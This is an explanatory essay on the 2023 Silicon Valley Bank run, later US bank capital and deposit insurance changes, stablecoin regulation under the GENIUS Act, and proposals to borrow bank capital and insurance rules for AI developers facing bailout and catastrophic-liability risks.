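Depositors took SVB's announcement as a sign of distress. On Thursday they asked to withdraw about $42 billion, nearly three times the bank's capital, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). SVB expected them to ask for another $100 billion on Friday, which would have brought the total to about 85 percent of its deposits. The share sale was not complete, and California's bank regulator closed SVB that morning. By comparison, Washington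 Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review.

SVB still owned bonds it could have borrowed against. But it had pledged little collateral to the Federal Reserve, had not tested its ability to borrow there, and could not quickly move bonds from the institutions holding them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concludes that better preparation might not have saved the bank but could have slowed its failure.

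Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against SVB, about three times as many as at similar banks. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but SVB failed before they delivered it. They had also postponed an examination of its interest-rate risk until later in 2023.

Investors had not done much better. Of the 24 analysts who covered the shares, 23 rated them "buy" or "hold" on March 1. Yet the economist Paul Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that the bank's public reports had already shown it was probably insolvent at market prices.

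### Why depositors ran on SVB and not on other banks

Many banks had similar losses. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru estimated that a year of rising rates had cut the market value of US banks' bonds and loans by an average of 10 percent. The total loss was about $2 trillion, close to the equity of the whole industry. The worst-hit 5 percent of banks had lost at least 20 percent.

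About a tenth of banks had larger losses than SVB, and about a tenth had less capital. SVB's reliance on uninsured deposits was much more unusual, as only 1 percent of banks funded a larger share of their assets with them. Jiang and colleagues also calculated that if half of all uninsured depositors had withdrawn, almost 190 banks would not have had enough left to repay their insured depositors.

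The $2 trillion figure leaves out a gain that most banks made when rates rose. Banks usually pay depositors much less than the market rate, so deposits save them more money when rates are high. *Deposit Franchise Runs* (Drechsler, Savov and colleagues, 2023) calls the value of these savings the deposit franchise, which disappears if the depositors leave.

Suppose the thin bank pays its depositors half the market rate and expects them to stay for five years. At a market rate of 2 percent it saves 1 a year on every 100 of deposits, which is worth about 4.5 today on its 95 of deposits. At 4 percent it saves twice as much, worth about 8.5. The bank with 40 of long-term bonds then looks like this:

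| | Rates at 2% | Rates at 4%, depositors stay | Rates at 4%, 40% leave | Rates at 4%, 94% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at market prices, minus debts | 5.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Value of cheap deposits | 4.5 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 | −1.0 |

If uninsured depositors hold 40 percent of deposits, roughly the national proportion, the bank survives even if they all leave. If they hold 94 percent, it survives only if they stay, so each of them has a reason to leave before the others. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a run hurts a bank because it forces the bank to liquidate its assets too early. Here the bank can sell its bonds immediately at a fair price and still fail.

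The bank could avoid the loss by buying only short-term assets. But if rates fell close to zero, cheap deposits would save it almost nothing while still costing money to service, and it would have no gain on long-term bonds to offset this. Drechsler and colleagues conclude that a bank can be safe in both cases only if it has enough capital to cover the loss of its uninsured deposit franchise. In the last column, the thin bank would need 1 more in capital. This account explains better than bond losses alone why most banks had no run in 2022.

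The Federal Reserve partly blamed social media for the speed of the run. Anthony Cookson and colleagues (2023) tested this with Twitter data. Banks that people had discussed more on Twitter before the crisis lost more of their share value during it, even after allowing for bond losses and uninsured deposits. Negative tweets also preceded falls in share prices within minutes, particularly tweets by members of the start-up community. But the study used data on share prices, not withdrawals, and the tweets may partly have reported news that investors were learning from other sources.

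New York Fed economists Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner (2024) found more direct evidence in payment records. They identified 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, mostly because a small number of large depositors left. The banks that survived did so mainly by borrowing. SVB's ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion, and many other depositors shared the same investors, so a few phone calls could have started the run on SVB even without Twitter.

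### The systemic risk exception

On the Friday that SVB closed, the FDIC planned to give insured depositors their money on Monday. Uninsured depositors would get part of theirs within a week and, for the rest, a claim on whatever the FDIC could collect. Many start-ups had payrolls to meet. Signature Bank in New York, where almost 90 percent of deposits were uninsured, lost a fifth of its deposits that Friday, according to *A Case for AXI* (2025), a paper on measuring banks' borrowing costs. New York's regulator closed it on Sunday, March 12.

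That evening Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, on the recommendation of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards, used the systemic risk exception to the FDIC's cheapest-method rule. The FDIC moved all the deposits of both banks into new temporary banks, which opened on Monday. First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, bought most of SVB's business two weeks later.

The exception did not protect shareholders or bondholders. SVB's parent company filed for bankruptcy on March 17, and its bondholders had to pursue their claims in court. Only global systemically important banks were required to maintain a minimum amount of loss-absorbing debt, so SVB had few bonds to take losses before its depositors did.

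The Federal Reserve also offered all banks one-year loans against government-backed bonds, valuing the bonds at face value. The thin bank could have borrowed 40 against bonds worth 33.5, so it would not have had to sell any. Contrary to Bagehot's rule, these loans exceeded the market value of the bonds securing them and cost little more than the market rate. They probably did a lot to stop other runs, but they also let banks put off dealing with their losses.

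First Republic, a San Francisco bank that had made cheap fixed-rate mortgages to wealthy customers, failed on May 1. Eleven large banks had placed $30 billion with it in March to restore confidence, but its other customers withdrew about $100 billion. The FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase, which took over all the deposits. Uninsured depositors therefore lost nothing, and the Treasury did not need to use the exception. The FDIC estimated its loss at $13 billion.

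### Did taxpayers pay?

The FDIC first estimated its loss on SVB at $20 billion, then cut the estimate to $16.1 billion in May 2023. Signature added about $2.4 billion. Without the exception, SVB's uninsured depositors would have borne most of the bank's loss, which was about 13 percent of the roughly $124 billion in deposits that remained after Thursday's withdrawals. A company with $10 million in the bank would have lost roughly $1.3 million, while one that withdrew its money on Thursday lost nothing.

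By law, banks must cover the cost of using the exception. In November 2023 the FDIC announced a special charge to raise about $16.3 billion, nearly all of it from large banks. Banks would pay 0.134 percent a year for two years on their uninsured deposits above the first $5 billion, so a bank with $105 billion of them would pay $134 million a year. Basing the charge on uninsured deposits was reasonable, because the guarantee had protected those deposits at the failed banks and calmed their owners at other banks.

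Taxpayers therefore paid only indirectly. Banks could deduct the charge from their taxable profits, which at a 21 percent tax rate cost the Treasury about $3.4 billion. The public also bore the risk of much larger losses, and it now backs a wider implicit guarantee for which banks do not pay. Large depositors have reason to expect the same treatment next time, at least at banks whose failure officials would fear.

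### Proposals to insure more deposits

The strongest argument for wider deposit insurance is that it would have stopped this run. Uninsured depositors also did little to discipline SVB. They funded its rapid growth and did not visibly react to its losses until March 8. Some had to bank there because SVB's loan agreements required borrowers to keep deposits with it. A start-up with $3 million set aside for wages is not well placed to judge a bank's bond portfolio when professional analysts have misjudged it.

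The expectation of rescue also favors the largest banks. *A Case for AXI* reports that the 25 largest American banks gained $110 billion of deposits in the panic, while the others lost $236 billion. Insuring large deposits at every bank would remove this advantage, and banks would pay premiums for a guarantee that some now get free.

But insurance would also have let SVB stay open while insolvent, as the thrifts did in the 1980s, and its managers could have gambled on interest rates with even less fear of a run. Banks have tended to take more risk when insurance covered more of their deposits. SVB's depositors acted late, but they forced its closure, which supervisors had not done.

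Unlimited insurance would also need a much larger fund. With about 40 percent of deposits now uninsured, the fund would need about $105 billion more to keep its present ratio to insured deposits. In May 2023 the FDIC therefore preferred to raise the limit only for business payment accounts, which companies use for wages and bills. Companies generally don't seek high interest rates on these accounts, so a risky bank would find it harder to grow by attracting these deposits.

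Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat, proposed a version of this in October 2025. Their *Main Street Depositor Protection Act* (2025) would have insured up to $10 million in payment accounts that earn no interest, 40 times the present limit and more than a hundred times the average American's yearly income. Banks with assets of up to $10 billion would have paid nothing extra for ten years, according to ICBA (2025), a lobby group for community banks that supported the bill. Larger banks would therefore have subsidized smaller banks' new coverage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent backed wider coverage.

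The $10 million bill reached a Senate committee hearing in February 2026. In March its sponsors introduced a new version, under which the FDIC would choose a limit between $250,000 and $5 million, according to Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's *Hyde-Smith, Colleagues Act to Shore Up Support for Community Lenders* and other sponsors' announcements. It was one of four deposit insurance bills that lawmakers announced on the same day, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (2026). A limit of $5 million or $10 million would have covered many of SVB's customers but made little difference to its ten largest accounts, which averaged $1.3 billion.

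Congress did make a smaller change in July 2026, in a housing law. A bank can already use a network to split a $5 million deposit among 20 banks, so that each part is within the insurance limit, and receive deposits from the other banks' customers in return. The law gives small banks more room to use these reciprocal deposits to compete for large corporate and municipal customers, as Williams (2026) explains in *Community banks notch rare victory in housing package*. Eugene Ludwig, a former Comptroller of the Currency who co-founded a company that runs such a network, welcomed the change in *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks* (Ludwig, 2026) but called for broader protection of depositors. Reciprocal deposits extend insurance to large customers without a vote to raise the limit, and the owners of these deposits have no more reason to watch the bank than other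 insured depositors do.

### Loans arranged in advance

Other proposals would leave the insurance limit alone and ensure that banks could pay uninsured depositors who withdrew their money. In 2024 the Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers and former officials, recommended that banks pledge enough collateral to the central bank in advance to cover all their runnable liabilities, much as Mervyn King had suggested. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, suggested a milder rule for larger banks that would cover only part of their uninsured deposits.

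SVB would have come close to meeting the strict version. If the Federal Reserve had agreed to lend 95 percent of the market value of its bonds and 60 percent of the value of its loans, and the rest of its assets had been cash, SVB could have raised about $160 billion against uninsured deposits of about $165 billion. That would have covered the $142 billion that depositors asked to withdraw on Thursday and Friday. But SVB would then have paid the Federal Reserve a market interest rate to replace deposits that had cost it very little, while still earning low rates on its bonds. By Seru's figures, it needed about $6 billion more equity to be solvent at market prices. If it had closed after the run, the Federal Reserve would have taken its collateral, and most of the shortfall would have fallen on the FDIC.

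## Lower US capital requirements and the growth of stablecoins, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, US regulators proposed raising capital requirements for banks with more than $100 billion of assets. The proposal would have applied the last parts of Basel III in the United States, including a charge for operational risk, meaning losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. It would have raised the affected banks' required common equity by about 16 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The increase for the largest banks would have been about 19 percent.

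Banks campaigned against the 2023 plan. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), from a think tank that also opposed the plan, counts more than 350 comment letters. Many critics warned that loans would move to lenders outside the banking system. In September 2024 Michael Barr, who led the plan at the Federal Reserve, offered a version that would raise the largest banks' capital requirement by 9 percent. He stepped down as vice chair for supervision in early 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, but remained a governor. His successor, Michelle Bowman, said she wanted rules that left total capital about the same. By April 2026 regulators had issued six rules and proposals that together would lower total capital.

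### A lower leverage requirement

The first rule to become final, in November 2025, eased the leverage ratio for the eight American global systemically important banks. They previously needed Tier 1 capital equal to 5 percent of total exposures at the parent company and 6 percent at bank subsidiaries. The parent now needs 3 percent plus half of its surcharge under the international formula, and a subsidiary needs at most 4 percent. A parent with a 2 percent surcharge and $1 trillion of exposures therefore needs $40 billion instead of $50 billion. The thin bank, at 5 percent, would have failed the old test for a subsidiary but passes the new one.

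The regulators' main concern was the market for US government debt. Under the old leverage rule, a dealer needed $5 of capital to buy $100 of Treasury bonds, though the risk weights required none. If shareholders require a return 10 percentage points higher than lenders do, that $5 costs the dealer 50 cents a year, which can exceed its profit on the trade. A 4 percent requirement lowers the cost to 40 cents. In March 2020 investors sold Treasury bonds faster than dealers could absorb them, and the Federal Reserve had to buy more than $1 trillion of them within weeks.

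Barr (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, doubted that the change would help Treasury trading, most of which takes place in separate dealer companies. The rule cut the requirement by $219 billion, or 28 percent, at bank subsidiaries but by only $13 billion at their parent companies. The agencies replied that the parents' own requirements would keep most of the $219 billion inside the groups, according to regreport.info's *Banking agencies revise leverage capital requirements for largest banks*. Barr still worried that a parent may fail without helping its bank, as SVB's did. The rule also reduced the loss-absorbing debt these groups must issue by $132 billion, which leaves less debt to bail in.

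Barr is probably right about panics, because a permanently lower requirement helps only if banks have not already used the extra room, and banks prefer to use it. In 2020 the Federal Reserve instead left Treasury bonds out of the ratio for a year, which gave dealers room when they needed it.

### The proposals of March 2026

On March 19, 2026, the agencies withdrew the 2023 plan and proposed three new rules. The first is a milder version of the Basel rules for the nine largest banks. These banks now calculate their risk-weighted assets twice, once with standard weights and once partly with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. The proposal would replace these calculations with a single method based mostly on standard weights. According to agency estimates reproduced by the law firm Debevoise (2026), the banks' assets weighted for credit risk would fall from $7.2 trillion to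 $6.2 trillion, but new charges, mainly for operational risk, would bring the total to $7.8 trillion, slightly more than today.

Many business loans would need less capital because the risk weight on a loan to a company that the bank itself rates as investment grade would fall from 100 to 65 percent. If all of the thin bank's 30 in business loans qualified, its risk-weighted assets would drop from 50 to 39.5. Its required common equity, at 7 percent of those assets, would drop from 3.50 to 2.77 before any charge for operational risk.

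The second proposal would cut the average surcharge on the eight global banks from 2.7 to 2.3 percent. The surcharge depends on a score that rises with a bank's size in dollars, so a bank that grows only as fast as the economy faces a higher surcharge over time. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Governor Christopher Waller called this a distortion. He supported tying the score to national output and undoing some of the past increases.

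Barr supported several technical changes but voted against all three proposals. His most specific objection in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (Barr, 2026) was to how the new score treats short-term borrowing from financial markets. The Federal Reserve had intended this borrowing to make up 20 percent of the score, but it came to about 30 percent because banks relied on it more than officials had expected. The proposal would bring it back to 20 percent. Barr replied that if banks use more of this funding, the danger is larger than the board first thought. This is one of his strongest objections because the runs of 2008 were mostly on such funding.

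The third proposal would lower risk weights for nearly all other banks. It would also make those with more than $100 billion of assets count most unrealized losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital, a requirement SVB did not face. Losses on held-to-maturity bonds, which made up most of SVB's losses, would still not count (Kress 2026, *Courting Crisis*, Money and Banking blog).

The agencies had not adopted the three rules by the start of December 2026. Bowman told a House committee on December 1 that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the Basel and surcharge rules soon. The board has scheduled a vote for December 10, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

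### The stress test

Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how far large banks' common equity ratios would fall in a severe recession, with unemployment of at least 10 percent. Each bank's projected fall, plus a year of dividends, becomes its stress capital buffer, which is at least 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets and replaces Basel's fixed conservation buffer. Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, arguing that it should let the public comment on the models and scenarios.

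On September 30, 2026, the board voted 6 to 1 to do so every year (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results. If a bank's test implies a buffer of 3 percent one year and 5 percent the next, its requirement will be 4 percent instead of 5. The Federal Reserve expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report on a Chinese financial news site).

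Averaging helps banks plan but delays the response when risk is rising. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) finds a bigger weakness in the test itself. The projected fall in banks' capital ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, mostly because high interest rates raised the income the test expects banks to earn. The test also assumes that rates fall in a recession, so it never covers one in which rates stay high and bonds keep losing value. A bank with SVB's bonds would look better on the test than it should.

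The board had frozen banks' capital buffers for 2026 at their old levels while it revised its stress test models. Barr, the only governor to vote against the freeze, warned in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that public consultation would make the tests stagnate.

### How a rise becomes a cut

If regulators adopted all six measures unchanged, required Tier 1 capital would fall by 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). The Basel proposal would raise the requirement for the nine largest banks by 1.6 percent, but the other measures more than cancel this:

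| Measure | Change in required Tier 1 capital | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lower leverage requirement | −2.3% | −2.3% |
| Basel proposal | +1.6% | −0.7% |
| Lower surcharge | −3.2% | −3.9% |
| Stress-test changes | −2.1% | −6.0% |

The last row includes new loss models proposed in 2025, so it is consistent with the Federal Reserve's later statement about the overall level only if most of the cut in that row comes from the models, not the averaging.

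Before November 2025, the leverage rule required these banks to have 99 percent as much capital as the risk-weighted rules did, so cutting only the risk-weighted requirement would have achieved little. The new leverage rule lowered the figure to 77 percent, so later cuts to the risk-weighted requirement could have more effect. Regulators had defended the leverage change by saying that the risk-weighted rules would still limit banks, and four months later they proposed to lower those too.

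Banks outside the top nine with more than $100 billion of assets would need 5.6 percent less capital overall, although having to count bond losses would by itself raise their requirement by 2.6 percent. Banks below that size would get the largest percentage cuts. A separate proposal would lower an optional leverage ratio from 9 to 8 percent for banks with less than $10 billion of assets.

Officials and critics gave different dollar figures. A Federal Reserve official put the total cut in common equity at $20 billion to $21 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. That estimate leaves out the leverage and stress-test changes. Barr included them and estimated that the global banks would need $60 billion less Tier 1 capital.

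### Cheaper loans or larger payouts

Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, argued that excessive requirements on low-risk activities had restricted credit and pushed mortgages and business loans to less regulated firms. Miran (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, agreed that borrowers bear part of the burden. Together with the stress-test changes, the proposals would cut the common equity the largest banks need for traditional loans by 10.6 percent and raise it for trading by 9.2 percent.

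The benefit to each borrower would be small. If a bank must fund each $100 of a loan with $10 of equity, a 10.6 percent cut in that requirement lets it replace about $1.06 of the equity with debt. If shareholders want a return 10 percentage points higher than lenders do, the bank saves about 0.11 percentage points, or about $320 a year on a $300,000 loan. Borrowers would get less if investors want higher returns from a riskier bank, or if the bank keeps some of the saving.

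Banks can also pay the freed capital out to shareholders. Kress and his co-authors report that the largest US banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026. They add that banks gained market share in lending between 2011 and 2016, while their requirements were rising. This is weak evidence that higher requirements don't reduce bank lending, because some rival lenders were still recovering from the crisis. But studies that found less lending after requirements rose mostly involved banks that had to find capital quickly, and they do not show that well-capitalized banks lend much more when requirements fall.

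Bowman and Barr also disagree about how far the US proposal departs from the Basel agreement. Barr counted more than 20 important departures that make the US version weaker. For example, Basel sets a floor under the capital that banks' own models require for trading risk, and the US proposal turns that floor into a cap. Bowman called the departures modest and said the largest one, a ban on banks' own models for credit risk, makes the US rules stricter than those abroad.

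Barr feared a "race to the bottom", and other countries were already watching what US regulators did. The European Union applied most of the final Basel rules in January 2025, but by the middle of that year it had twice postponed the part on trading risk, the second time to 2027. Britain delayed its whole version until January 2027 and the part on banks' own trading models until 2028. The Bank of England has also lowered its capital benchmark for the banking system, while Switzerland is moving toward stricter rules for UBS.

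### Stablecoins as runnable liabilities

While regulators were reducing requirements for banks, Congress wrote the first federal rules for stablecoins. A stablecoin is a digital token that a company sells for a dollar and promises to buy back for a dollar on request. The company invests the dollar in the meantime. Most holders use stablecoins to trade other crypto assets or send money abroad. The value of stablecoins in circulation was about $130 billion at the end of 2023 and passed $300 billion in October 2025, equal to about 1.5 percent of US bank deposits. The two largest are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle.

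Stablecoin holders can run on an issuer, and issuers have very little equity to absorb losses. Acker and Jacewitz found that four large issuers had capital averaging 0.9 percent of their assets from 2020 to 2023, compared with about 9.5 percent at banks. Using Merton's formula, they estimated that insuring the tokens would cost about 3.2 cents a year per dollar, far more than the FDIC charges any bank. However, they had to infer the riskiness of the assets from the tokens' market prices, which also move with sentiment among crypto traders. An issuer that held only three-month Treasury bills would lose 0.9 percent of its assets, enough to wipe out that capital, only if interest rates jumped by about 3.6 percentage points, so insuring it would cost almost nothing.

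Issuers also own other assets. Circle announced on the evening of March 10, 2023, that $3.3 billion of the roughly $40 billion backing USDC was on deposit at SVB, which had failed that morning. The next day USDC traded as low as about 87 cents. If Circle had lost the whole deposit, the backing would still have been worth about 92 cents a token. If holders had then redeemed half the tokens at a dollar, only 84 cents would have been left to back each of the rest. Investors in the Reserve Primary Fund faced the same problem in 2008. The government's guarantee of SVB's deposits also rescued USDC, which then went back to a dollar.

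### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to back each token with at least a dollar of cash, bank deposits, Treasury bills that mature within 93 days, or similar short-term assets. Issuers must publish the details of this backing every month. If an issuer fails, token holders have first claim on these assets. The government does not insure the tokens, and issuers may not suggest that it does. Regulators set capital requirements for issuers, but the law limits these to what an issuer needs to keep operating.

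The law takes effect by January 18, 2027, at the latest. Regulators were supposed to finish the detailed rules by July 2026, but the Federal Reserve was still working on its own in December, according to a summary of Bowman's testimony in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (*美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”*, 2026). Exchanges have until July 2028 to stop offering Americans tokens from issuers that do not comply. This deadline matters for Tether, whose backing has included gold, bitcoin and loans.

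US law bars stablecoin issuers from paying interest on their tokens. Banks asked for this ban because they feared losing deposits, and they have since complained that exchanges can still pay customers rewards for keeping stablecoins. Similarly, the caps on bank deposit interest introduced in 1933 later led savers to move their money into money market funds.

Total bank deposits don't necessarily fall when people buy stablecoins. If a saver moves $100 from a bank to a stablecoin issuer, and the issuer uses it to buy a Treasury bill from a pension fund, the $100 ends up in the pension fund's bank account. But an insured household deposit has become part of a large uninsured one, which costs the bank more and is more likely to be withdrawn in a panic.

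### Narrow banks or money market funds?

Supporters of stablecoins compare them to narrow banks, which back payments with safe assets and leave lending to others. An issuer that held only Treasury bills would come close to John Cochrane's proposal, and one that could keep all its backing in a Federal Reserve account would be close to the Chicago plan.

Critics compare stablecoin issuers to money market funds or banks. Acker and Jacewitz quote Gary Gorton and colleagues, who call stablecoins "economically equivalent to deposits." The law lets issuers hold bank deposits far above the insurance limit, as Circle did at SVB. An issuer without a central bank account must sell its Treasury bills to meet a run, and dealers could not absorb all the Treasury bonds investors wanted to sell in March 2020.

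Both comparisons can be right, depending on what an issuer owns. The 2008 run on money market funds spared those that held only government debt. Stablecoins backed by Treasury bills would probably do well in a similar panic, but those with large uninsured bank deposits would not. Regulators' limits on such deposits may therefore matter more than their small capital requirements.

Stablecoin holders have no legal claim on taxpayers, but neither did investors in money market funds in 2008 or SVB's uninsured depositors in 2023, and the government protected both groups within days.

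## Proposals to apply bank rules to AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Companies that develop advanced AI systems have no legal claim on taxpayers either, but people have begun to ask whether the government would let one fail. Several writers have proposed regulating these companies with rules that borrow from capital requirements and deposit insurance. The public could end up paying if a developer ran out of money and was rescued, as banks have been. It could also end up paying if a developer caused a disaster and couldn't cover the damage, for example if its system helped someone shut down a power grid. Politicians have argued mostly about rescues, but nearly all the proposed rules deal with damage.

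### The backstop remark and public stakes

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested in an interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. According to *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, Friar cited AI's economic importance and the need to stay ahead of China, then retracted the remark after a public outcry. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no bailout. A few weeks later he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession.

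*How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, by Leicht, argues that OpenAI can gain from looking too big to fail even if no rescue ever comes. Investors and data-center builders feel safer dealing with a company they expect the state to protect, and politicians hesitate to withdraw their support from it. Large banks benefit from an implicit guarantee in much the same way. Leicht thinks Friar's remark damaged this advantage because it forced the White House to publicly deny the protection that investors had been free to assume.

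In 2026 the debate turned to whether the government should own part of these companies. On June 5 President Trump said it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund and reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. By early July OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a stake, but Anthropic and the White House had not discussed one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). When asked again in the autumn, Trump told *Time*, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

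Anthropic promised at least 5 percent of its shares to a public-benefit fund that October, according to Rao (2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). The company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion at its stock market listing, which would make a 5 percent stake worth about $70 billion. Stakes like this would give the public part of any gains but do little to cover the public's losses, because the shares would fall furthest if the company failed or caused a disaster.

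### Are AI developers too big to fail?

Much of the American stock market now depends on AI. According to the Open Markets Institute, eight US technology companies made up 36 percent of the value of the S&P 500 in March 2026, compared with 15 percent for the eight largest at the peak of the dot-com boom. About 60 percent of Americans own shares. Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) adds that people who own no AI shares would also bear some of the risk of a downturn.

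The Open Markets report nevertheless opposes a bailout, partly because technology companies are not like banks and their collapse would spread less financial damage. Anthropic's accounts support this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. It had also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, but its suppliers cannot all demand that money at once, as depositors can. If investors lost confidence, Anthropic would have trouble raising new money, but it would have far longer to respond than Silicon Valley Bank did.

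An AI developer's failure could still hurt other companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that one company bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders. Such losses would cause a panic mainly if they fell on lenders funded by runnable liabilities, as the investment banks were in 2008.

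Leicht gives political reasons to doubt that a government would rescue OpenAI. Governments saved Lockheed in 1971 because it built weapons and the carmakers in 2008 and 2009 because they employed so many people, but OpenAI has few employees. Other firms could use its data centers and chips, and a crash would weaken the claim that AI is vital to the country. But Leicht also doubts that the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's collapse, which would make it hard for a government to protect AI without protecting OpenAI.

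Bailouts have opponents on the right and the left. *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (Horowitz, 2026) compares the current drift toward a bailout with the rescues of 2008, which helped to start the Tea Party movement. *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urges Democrats to refuse to bail out the industry. In November, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis's organization, the Revolving Door Project, asked the party to rule out public money under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026).

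*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to refuse help to the victims of a major disaster. Governments' responses to the crises of 2008 and 2023 support this, at least for banks.

A government could also keep the useful parts of a failed developer without rescuing its investors. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose turning the research teams into national laboratories and running the computing centers like public utilities, without protecting executives or shareholders. This resembles the resolution of a bank, in which customers keep their service and the owners lose their money. But taxpayers would have to fund the research, and Schneier and Sanders expect this only after private investors have decided that the research is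 unprofitable.

Porcaro (2026) suggests in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the state could take control for even less money. Two special classes of Anthropic shares carry control of the board and a majority of the votes but no claim on the company's profits. The US Constitution requires fair payment for seized property, and a court might price those shares far below $1.4 trillion. Porcaro expects lawsuits and thinks a seizure is unlikely soon.

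### Harm that a company cannot pay for

A company's shareholders can lose no more than the company has. As an illustration, suppose a developer has $50 billion of equity and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the shareholders bear only 1 percent of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. Now suppose that safety work costing $1 billion a year would halve the chance of the disaster:

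| Expected yearly loss, $ billion | 1% chance | 0.5% chance | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Victims and taxpayers | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The work is worth $2.5 billion to everyone together, but the shareholders would pay $1 billion to save $0.25 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because no court can make it pay the full damages. Its owners have the same right to walk away that Merton priced for the owners of an insured bank. But a deposit insurer has agreed to take the remaining loss and charges a premium for it, while the victims of an AI disaster have not agreed to bear that loss.

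The illustration leaves out the future profits that shareholders would lose. If a developer is worth $1.4 trillion and a disaster would destroy it, a 1 percent annual chance of disaster costs shareholders an average of $14 billion a year, more than the $5 billion of expected harm. That gives them a strong reason to be careful, as bank owners had when a license brought years of comfortable profits. But the lost profits would not compensate victims. The deterrent also weakens if a cautious company expects to lose those profits to a faster rival, as Friedman describes competition among AI developers in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. Some disasters would also cost far more than any company is worth. Friedman puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and a 1 percent annual chance of a loss that size is an expected loss of $160 billion a year.

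The main proposals differ in who would cover harm beyond the company's own means and in what would set the price:

| Proposal | Who pays beyond the company's own means | What sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve from revenue | Nobody | The model's risk tier |
| Shared liability | Other developers, afterwards | Computing power and revenue |
| Government insurer | The state, which has collected fees | A survey of experts |
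| Mandatory private insurance | An insurer, up to a limit | The insurer's own assessment |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, up to what they put in | A safety index |

### A reserve from revenue

A former investment-bank trader who now works in AI research has proposed the closest copy of the Basel rules. Developers would set aside part of their revenue from tokens, the units of text they charge customers for. The share would be 1 to 3 percent for a narrow model if mathematical proofs covered more than 80 percent of its outputs, 5 to 10 percent for a general model that had passed outside testing, and 20 to 35 percent or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody could verify. These figures are illustrative. The idea is that developers would choose safer designs to free up money, and that investors would value riskier companies less.

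The proposal confuses capital with reserves. Suppose the developer in the illustration earns $40 billion from tokens and moves an amount equal to 35 percent of that, $14 billion, from its existing cash into a reserve. It still has $50 billion of equity, so its shareholders have no more to lose and its victims have no more to collect. The reserve would help victims if the law kept other creditors away from it, or if the company would otherwise have spent the money, but it would still cover less than 3 percent of the $500 billion. A rule that made shareholders put in another $14 billion would do more.

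A second objection is that banks face capital rules because they borrow from the public and lend to the economy, which AI developers do not do. The proposer accepts that the most serious dangers of AI are not financial, but replies that money is the means of influence available to policymakers. The proposer argues that fines would work less well because no company would set money aside in advance to pay them.

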